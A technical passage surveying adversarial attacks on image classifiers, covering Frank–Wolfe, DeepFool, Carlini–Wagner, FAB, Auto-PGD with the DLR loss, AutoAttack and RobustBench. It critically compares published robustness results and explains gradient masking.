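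Such tables can't show whether momentum helps a white-box attacker, because the simpler attack already succeeds every time. Against robust networks there is room for improvement, and Croce and Hein include a momentum term in their version of PGD. But the variants that followed mainly help attacks transfer to other models. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) combines its own technique with several of them and claims to be the best based on transferability. Ranking high on transferability is weak evidence that an attack is better for measuring the robustness of a network whose weights are available.

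### Frank–Wolfe attacks

PGD steps out of the permitted set and then has to come back. A Frank–Wolfe attack never leaves it. At each step the attacker finds the perturbation $v$ in the budget that most raises the linearised loss, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,v_k, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}$$

The new perturbation is a weighted average of two permitted ones, so it cannot exceed the budget. The derivation of FGSM already gave $v$ for each norm. For $\ell_\infty$ it is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and since $\gamma_0 = 1$, the first step from an unaltered image is the same as FGSM. For $\ell_1$, $v$ changes only one pixel value, using the whole budget, so after ten steps at most ten values have changed.

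*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the idea with momentum and proved a convergence rate of $O(1/\sqrt{T})$ after $T$ steps. When the loss has many local maxima, this rate describes how fast the search settles but does not guarantee that the search settles at the highest point.

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) compared these attacks with PGD on a logistic classifier, a convolutional network (ResNet-56) and a vision transformer. They conclude that the plain Frank–Wolfe method did the most damage on all three. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten steps with an $\ell_1$ budget of 64/255, the largest they tried on the two deep networks.

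| Attack | ResNet-56 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37 | 97.28 |
| PGD | 94.19 | 97.28 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 92.08 | 92.08 (doubtful) |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 92.13 | 97.22 |

The transformer's Frank–Wolfe figure looks like a copying error. For that attack, Korotkova and Katrutsa report the same accuracies for the transformer as for ResNet-56 at all four budgets, and the same average number of changed values, 2.78. After five steps, the same attack had left the transformer's accuracy at 97.21 per cent. Without that row, no $\ell_1$ attack in the comparison lowers the transformer's accuracy by more than 0.07 points, so the remaining results give no reason to think that Frank–Wolfe attacks are especially effective against transformers.

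It gives no reason to think transformers are robust either, because the budget is tiny. An $\ell_1$ limit of 64/255 allows 64 grey levels of change in total, enough to alter one of the transformer's 150,528 input values noticeably. The FGSM attack reported alongside brings the transformer down to 12.67 per cent, but its $\ell_\infty$ limit of 64/255 lets every input value change by up to 64 levels at once.

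Frank–Wolfe's lead over PGD on ResNet-56 should also be interpreted cautiously, because it probably reflects a poor match between PGD's step and the $\ell_1$ norm more than any benefit of avoiding projection. PGD spread its 64-level budget over an average of 2,957 values, changing each by about a fiftieth of a level. Saving the image in whole grey levels would erase these changes. A step suited to $\ell_1$ would concentrate on the values with the largest gradients, as Frank–Wolfe does. Frank–Wolfe was about a hundred times faster on ResNet-56, but on the transformer ten steps of either method took between four and five seconds.

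## Finding the smallest change that causes an error: DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

A PGD run tests one budget at a time. If it finds nothing at 4/255, a change of 5/255 might still have worked, and if it succeeds, a change of 1/255 might have been enough. Minimum-distance attacks, also called minimum-norm attacks, drop the budget and look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

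Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe a trade-off between finding the smallest perturbation and raising the loss, as PGD does. Raising the loss further makes the classifier more confident in its error but requires a larger perturbation, while shrinking the perturbation leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier only slightly favours the wrong class.

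### One distance per image gives the whole curve

Once an attacker has a distance $d_n$ for each of $N$ images, robust accuracy at any budget is a matter of counting:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_n > \varepsilon\right]$$

An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has distance zero. Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ distances for five images are 0, 2, 3, 7 and 12 grey levels. Accuracy is then 80 per cent with no attack, 40 per cent at 4/255 and 20 per cent at 8/255. An attack that misses the nearest adversarial example overestimates the distance, so the whole curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as is any robust accuracy measured with an attack.

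In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the curve because two classifiers' curves can cross. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one of their CIFAR-10 networks led another by 71.1 to 58.9 per cent, but fell behind at larger budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks they tested, 17 moved at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking as the budget varied. Some of these reversals may have little practical importance, since a large enough perturbation also changes what a person sees in the image.

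### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest linear boundary

For a linear classifier the smallest change has a formula. Take two classes and a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ whose sign gives the answer. A perturbation changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w^\top\delta = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top\delta|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is therefore

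$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}, \qquad\text{reached by}\qquad \delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

For $\ell_\infty$, a change $\delta$ can shift the score by at most $\lVert w\rVert_1\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, so the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_1$ and every value changes by the same magnitude. The following example uses two pixel values, a score of 0.6 and weights (0.3, 0.4), in arbitrary units and ignoring the limits on valid pixels.

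| Norm | Distance | Change to the two values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | −0.72, −0.96 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 | −0.86, −0.86 |

Both perturbations bring the score to zero. The $\ell_2$ solution changes the second value more because that value has the larger weight.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to networks. The attack replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, the attack then enlarges the total perturbation by 2 per cent. In the linear example, this changes the score from zero to −0.012.

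With many classes, there is a boundary between the true class $y$ and each rival $k$, where their logits are equal. At the current image $x'$, the estimated distance to that boundary is

$$d_k = \frac{z_y(x') - z_k(x')}{\lVert\nabla z_k(x') - \nabla z_y(x')\rVert_2}$$

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class, steps to the nearest boundary along $\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$, and repeats. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a rival whose logit trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 1 is at distance 1, while one that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 4 is at distance 0.5.

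Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change. For example, take a single pixel value $t$ with the score $4-t^2$. The boundary at $t=2$ is 1 unit from the starting point $t=1$. The score at the start is 3 and its slope is −2, so DeepFool steps 1.5 units to $t=2.5$. It stops there because the label has changed, although the step was 50% longer than necessary.

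DeepFool took fewer than three steps on average. On GoogLeNet, a convolutional ImageNet network, its perturbations averaged 0.0019 times the $\ell_2$ length of the image and took 0.8 seconds each to compute. FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as long. That ratio overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM is designed for $\ell_\infty$ and used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool 90 per cent of them. In $\ell_\infty$, on smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network both methods found perturbations of nearly equal length, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and L-BFGS more than 50.

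A poor estimate of distance can also hide changes in a model. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, distances measured with FGSM exaggerated the improvement. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, but FGSM did not.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accepted a much longer search in return for smaller perturbations. Their attack is targeted at a chosen class $t$. An optimiser cannot easily handle the requirement $C(x+\delta)=t$, because the predicted class changes abruptly, so they replaced it with a penalty. The $\ell_2$ version minimises

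$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

The squared length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ keeps the image close to the original. The function $g$ is a margin loss, the amount by which the target's logit falls below the highest of the others. If the logits are 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for bird, and the target is dog, then $g$ is 2. With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 0, the loss is zero once dog's logit matches the highest of the others. From then on only the distance penalty acts, so the search settles at the boundary. With $\kappa=5$, the loss keeps falling until dog leads by 5, which makes the perturbation larger but the error harder to undo.

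The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the linear example with weights (0.3, 0.4), the minimum is at $\delta = -cw/2$ for small $c$, which leaves a score of $0.6 - 0.125c$. With $c=2$, the search stops at a score of 0.35 and the label is unchanged. With $c=4.8$, it just reaches the boundary at (−0.72, −0.96), the same perturbation that the formula gave. A larger $c$ does no harm in the linear case, but in a network it makes the first steps follow the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. Each round runs 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

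Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum, because it changes the point they are tracking. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable $w$, with no limits on its value, and set

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w)+1\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the change of variable always produces a valid image. For example, $w=0$ gives a mid-grey pixel and $w=2$ gives a pixel value of 0.98. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests against random target classes, the average distance was similar with the change of variable (3.47) and with clipping (3.41).

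The choice of loss mattered far more. Of the seven losses Carlini and Wagner tried, the best gave results three times as good as the worst. A loss based on the target's probability needed an average $c$ of about a million, because that probability barely changes near the original image. Farther away, the probability changed sharply, and such a large $c$ made the loss outweigh the distance penalty. With the change of variable, this loss succeeded against only 55 per cent of random targets, while the margin loss succeeded every time.

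Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks use the same margin loss as their $\ell_2$ attack. The $\ell_0$ attack runs the $\ell_2$ attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the $\ell_2$ attack fails. The $\ell_\infty$ attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success. Minimising the $\ell_\infty$ norm directly fails because it penalises only the largest change, so the search oscillates between pixels.

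Carlini and Wagner's untargeted $\ell_2$ attack needed an average distance of 0.32 on Inception v3, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Rounding to whole grey levels can undo changes this small, so they checked that each successful attack still worked after rounding.

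### Softmax saturation and defensive distillation

Softmax saturation occurs when the logits are so far apart that the softmax probabilities are nearly 0 or 1 and stop responding to small changes in the image. For example, if there are two classes and the true class's logit is higher by 5, the other class has a probability of 0.7 per cent. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the difference to 500 and lowers that probability to about $10^{-217}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This scaling doesn't change which class has the higher logit for any image, so every adversarial example still exists.

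The gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy weights each logit's gradient by $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$, and all of these weights now round to zero. A targeted attack would keep a usable gradient in exact arithmetic, because the weight on the target's logit is close to −1, but a program that computes the target's probability before taking its logarithm loses this gradient to rounding. The margin loss avoids both problems because its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients.

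Defensive distillation produced this saturation by accident. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, then trained a second network of the same size, also at temperature $T$, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. At test time, they set the temperature back to 1. The second network learns logits about $T$ times larger to compensate for the division during training, and they stay that large at test time. In networks trained by Carlini and Wagner, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at $T=100$.

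Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent, and that it shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also protected against FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence before the end of the summer. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack reached its chosen target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images. A month later, their new attacks succeeded on 100 per cent of images in all three norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

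Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. The evidence for this is strong on MNIST. Across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. On CIFAR-10 their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the average $\ell_2$ distance for random targets rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. But the average distance to the easiest wrong class was still only 0.36, below the now usual budget of 0.5.

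Saturation does not fully explain the earlier failures. Dividing the logits by $T$ again made L-BFGS work, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also bypassed the defence without using its gradients, by attacking an ordinary MNIST network with $\kappa$ raised to 40. The resulting adversarial examples transferred to the distilled network almost every time.

### FAB: following the boundary back towards the image

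The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, uses DeepFool's linear approximation but biases the search towards the original image. At each step, it finds the nearest linearised boundary and projects both the current image and the original onto it. Both projections keep pixel values within the valid range, whereas DeepFool ignores this range when projecting and clips afterwards. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, moved slightly further to help it cross the true boundary.

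When the new point is misclassified, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continues. In the example with score $4-t^2$, DeepFool stopped at $t=2.5$. FAB would move back to 2.35 and linearise again. Ignoring the extra push, its next point would be 2.03, which is still misclassified and almost at the true boundary. After the last step, FAB runs a short search along the line to the original image for a smaller perturbation. It can also restart from random points near the image.

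Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect FAB, because the constant cancels in the formula for $d_k$. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network from Pang and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2 per cent accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9 per cent, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5 per cent. FAB left 0.3 per cent without either adjustment. PGD needs only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can use tiny gradients, but not entries that round to zero.

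### Adjusting the budget during the search

A more recent approach keeps PGD's steps but changes the budget during the run. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) as a search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which an adversarial example exists. Scionis and colleagues applied this idea to a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and called the result APGDmin. APGDmin estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient and uses this estimate as its first budget. If a step produces an error, the attack shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far; otherwise, it enlarges the budget. These adjustments become finer during the run, and at intervals the attack halves its step size and returns to the best example it has found.

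They then combined APGDmin with other minimum-distance attacks, keeping the smallest distance for each image. They compared the combination with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run at one budget, on 13 networks they had not used to design it. In $\ell_2$, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual budgets, even at its lowest setting of 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. At 12,000 passes, it lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. In $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack remained ahead by an average of 0.2 points.

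### Which attack to use, and what it costs

A fixed-budget attack suits a claim about one budget, because it can stop at the first error it finds within that budget. It also suits adversarial training, which needs a damaging example within the budget after only a few steps. A minimum-distance attack is better suited to producing a full curve across budgets, or to comparing models whose robustness differs widely, because it avoids repeating the work at every budget.

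Croce and Hein compared $\ell_2$ attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The third column gives the largest accuracy gap between each attack and the best attack on the same network at the same budget.

| Attack | Average accuracy (%) | Largest gap to best (points) | Time for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.10 | 91.4 | not reported |
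| Carlini–Wagner | 45.09 | 65.4 | 3,691 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 44.94 | 64.8 | 31,900 for five budgets |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.41 | 8.4 | 1,209 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.57 | 1.6 | 12,093 |

DeepFool is much faster than the others, so it is useful for a rough estimate, but with a gap of 91.4 points it cannot be the only evidence for a robustness claim. Carlini–Wagner also failed badly in at least one case, although it succeeded in every test in 2016.

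FAB's advantage depends on the dataset and the norm. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger in both $\ell_2$ (31.75 per cent against FAB's 33.24) and $\ell_\infty$ (26.91 against 27.83), although FAB was stronger in $\ell_1$. Standard FAB also needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein offer a version that considers one rival class at a time.

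Iteration counts are a poor way to compare how much computation attacks use, because a PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, while a FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward. Cinà and colleagues instead gave every attack the same limit on total passes. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, as well as inconsistent results from different implementations of the same attack. Many implementations also returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one was closer to the original. A weak result may therefore be due to the attack code, and running a second implementation is an easy way to check.

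## Choosing losses and step sizes: AutoAttack and standard evaluation

PGD requires a step size and a loss, and a poor choice of either makes a network look more robust than it is. The designer of the defence under test often chooses both, and has little incentive to look for better settings once the attack has failed. In 2020 Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, and the field's main leaderboard now uses it.

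### How a fixed step size fails

Suppose an attack can change a single pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, the loss peaks at a change of +3, and the classifier makes an error only between +2.5 and +3.5. With a step of 4, PGD moves from the original to +4, where the gradient points back, and then alternates between 0 and +4. With a step of 0.05, it moves towards the peak but reaches only +2 after 40 steps. Both runs miss an adversarial example well inside the budget. A step that starts at 4 and shrinks would find it. After PGD reaches +4, a step of 2 makes it alternate between +2 and +4, and a step of 1 from either point takes it to +3.

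Croce and Hein found that the loss in standard PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps did not give better results either. The number of iterations a paper reports is therefore a poor guide to how strong its attack was.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, or APGD, sets the step size according to how the attack is going, and the user chooses only the number of iterations. It begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, with $P$ standing for projection onto the permitted set and $\eta_k$ for the current step size, each iteration computes

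$$u_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\right), \qquad x_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + 0.75\,(u_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

The first formula is an ordinary PGD step. The second adds momentum by mixing in a quarter of the previous movement.

At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
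- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps search a smaller area and that point is the most promising place to search. The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly runs through 1, 2, 3, 4, three in every four steps raise it, so the run passes the first test without making progress.

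The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. For 100 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula puts them at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At least 15 of the 19 steps between the first two must raise the loss for the attack to keep its step size. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 grey levels and, if the attack halves it at every checkpoint, ends at a sixteenth of a level.

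Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes each) on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Using cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00 per cent, compared with 54.84 per cent for the version of PGD that won most often. Switching APGD to the loss described next had a much larger effect, reducing average accuracy to 48.53 per cent.

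### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The cross-entropy gradient can vanish when the logits are far apart, the softmax saturation that made defensive distillation look effective. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ and so on,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

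The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, which makes the loss positive only when the classifier is wrong. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged, and a positive constant multiplying every logit cancels in the ratio. The attack should not depend on either operation, because neither changes the predicted class.

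This example uses logits of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, and then multiplies them by 100. The weights in the table show how much each logit's gradient contributes to the input gradient.

| | Logits 6, 4, 1 | Logits 600, 400, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cross-entropy weights | −0.124, 0.118, 0.006 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −2/5 = −0.4 | −200/500 = −0.4 |
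| DLR weights | −0.12, 0.20, −0.08 | −0.0012, 0.0020, −0.0008 |

In the second column, the runner-up's true probability is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The DLR weights are a hundred times smaller than before, but the gradients of the logits are a hundred times larger, so the input gradient is exactly the same.

The numerator alone is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, and it would also keep a usable gradient here. Croce and Hein divide by the spread of the logits because an extreme enough rescaling could in principle defeat the margin loss too. The division also favours inputs where the runner-up is close to the top class and well ahead of the third. In their tests, attacks with the margin loss left the same network with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks with DLR, and never with more than 5 points less.

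A targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen class $t$, and needs a different denominator. If $t$ were the third-ranked class, the original formula would give $-(6-1)/(6-1) = -1$ whatever the logits were, so the loss would have zero gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use a denominator that subtracts the average of the third and fourth logits from the top one. With a fourth logit of −3, the loss for the third class is $-5/7$, and it now changes with the image.

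The loss an attack uses can determine whether a network appears robust. A CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30 per cent of unaltered images correctly. APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67 per cent, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16 per cent.

### Vanishing gradients without a defence

Saturation can also arise in ordinary training. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a linear support vector machine, three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all undefended, to decide from scans of 40 by 50 pixels whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and nearly all the models were more than 99.9 per cent accurate on clear bubbles. Many of their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-20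 trained only on clear bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test bubbles.

Two similar-looking marks show how this happens. For one, the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. Standard 32-bit numbers lose precision below about $10^{-38}$, and the calculation rounded this probability to zero. For the other, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, so the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$ and the gradient remained nonzero.

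The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-20 trained on a larger set that included ambiguous marks. Both rows use APGD.

| Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy row cannot be right. True robust accuracy never rises with the budget, because a larger budget still permits every image that a smaller one does. At 255/255 the attacker can turn an empty bubble into a filled one, so the true accuracy there must be zero. Anyone can check a published result in these two ways without designing a better attack. The network trained only on clear bubbles kept 100 per cent accuracy at 255/255 under cross-entropy, a result that fails the second check.

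The two losses gave almost identical results for the support vector machine and for CaiT, one of the transformers, so neither had the problem.

Mahmood and colleagues believe theirs is the first report of such masking in models without a defence. With two classes there is no third logit, so their version of the DLR loss keeps only the numerator, which is the margin loss. The study is good evidence for bypassing the softmax, but it doesn't test whether DLR's denominator helps.

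Overstating robustness matters more than usual here because even a low attack success rate can change an election. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a race with a 2-point margin in which 12 per cent of voters make no choice. If an attacker alters every ballot and one alteration in ten works, the candidate who should have lost can win.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

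1. APGD on cross-entropy, with no target class, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
3. FAB, the minimum-distance attack that follows the class boundary back towards the image, for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a search without gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leave out 990 on ImageNet. Targeting several classes in turn is usually stronger than an untargeted attack. On one CIFAR-10 network from Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.41 per cent under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 35.93 per cent under the targeted version.

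Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, needs only the class scores. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it repeatedly picks a random square of the image and sets the perturbation inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in each colour channel. It keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Because the attack uses no gradients, it can expose a network whose apparent robustness comes from gradients that vanish or point the wrong way.

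AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, so later attacks can skip images that earlier ones have already broken. Running all four on an image that survives them takes about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomised classifiers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. For the other classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

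The next table gives the results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 networks from Carmon and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Chan and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The budget is 8/255 for the first three and 0.031 for the last.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
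| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Carmon's adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy, and AutoAttack's figure is only 0.01 points lower than the lowest of them. On Zhang and Xu's network, the attack using cross-entropy loss gives a robust accuracy close to the published one, but about 35 points higher than AutoAttack's. FAB fails completely on Xiao's network, where Square Attack does best.

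APGD on the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy. The other three attacks are therefore useful mainly for the occasional defence on which targeted APGD falls short, and add little on other networks.

### RobustBench

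Many of the networks that Croce and Hein re-tested came from papers claiming the best robustness yet, and several were less robust than the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard to make such claims comparable. It tests every entry with AutoAttack at a fixed budget and provides a library of the trained models. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but points out that it lists no ordinarily trained networks, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy was lost in making each model robust. According to *VanillaBench*, this loss is smaller in recent models but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

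To enter RobustBench, a classifier must in general have non-zero input gradients and use no randomness or optimisation loop at prediction time. These rules are meant to exclude defences that disable gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples. They also exclude randomised defences, which therefore need separate evaluation. Provably robust models are accepted, and outsiders can submit better attacks on the listed models. RobustBench shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated.

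In April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network from 2024. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. It classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack.

The second-placed network had an accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, higher than that of the first-placed network. It is the first-placed network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which adjusts the network's internal values after training. It ranks second because a modified attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. This attack used the real MeanSparse operation in the forward pass and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.

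In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, MeanSparse likewise raised a network's AutoAttack accuracy from 42.67 to 44.78 per cent, and the modified attack reduced it to 42.25 per cent. In both cases, the lowest accuracy found with MeanSparse is below the lowest found without it, so the apparent gains of one and a half to two points may have come entirely from AutoAttack's failure to handle the added operation.

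### How reliable is AutoAttack?

A proof of robustness provides the most direct check on an attack's accuracy estimate. Croce and Hein's re-test included one MNIST network with such a proof, from Zhang and colleagues. AutoAttack left it with 93.96 per cent accuracy, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32 per cent, so AutoAttack's estimate was at most 0.64 points too high. However, the designers trained this network to make such proofs possible, so the result may not carry over to other networks.

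For most networks, the only available check is a different attack. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use a program called AutoAE to choose the ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. If one attack breaks 300 images in 50 iterations and another breaks 400 in 100, AutoAE adds the first, because it breaks 6 images per iteration and the other breaks 4. When choosing the next attack, it counts only the images that the first one missed.

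Liu and colleagues prove that this greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and another for $\ell_2$, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two networks that ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. They then ran both, without further adjustment, on 45 highly ranked defences from RobustBench. On 44 defences, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatically built ensemble. On 29, they gave the lowest accuracy anyone had found.

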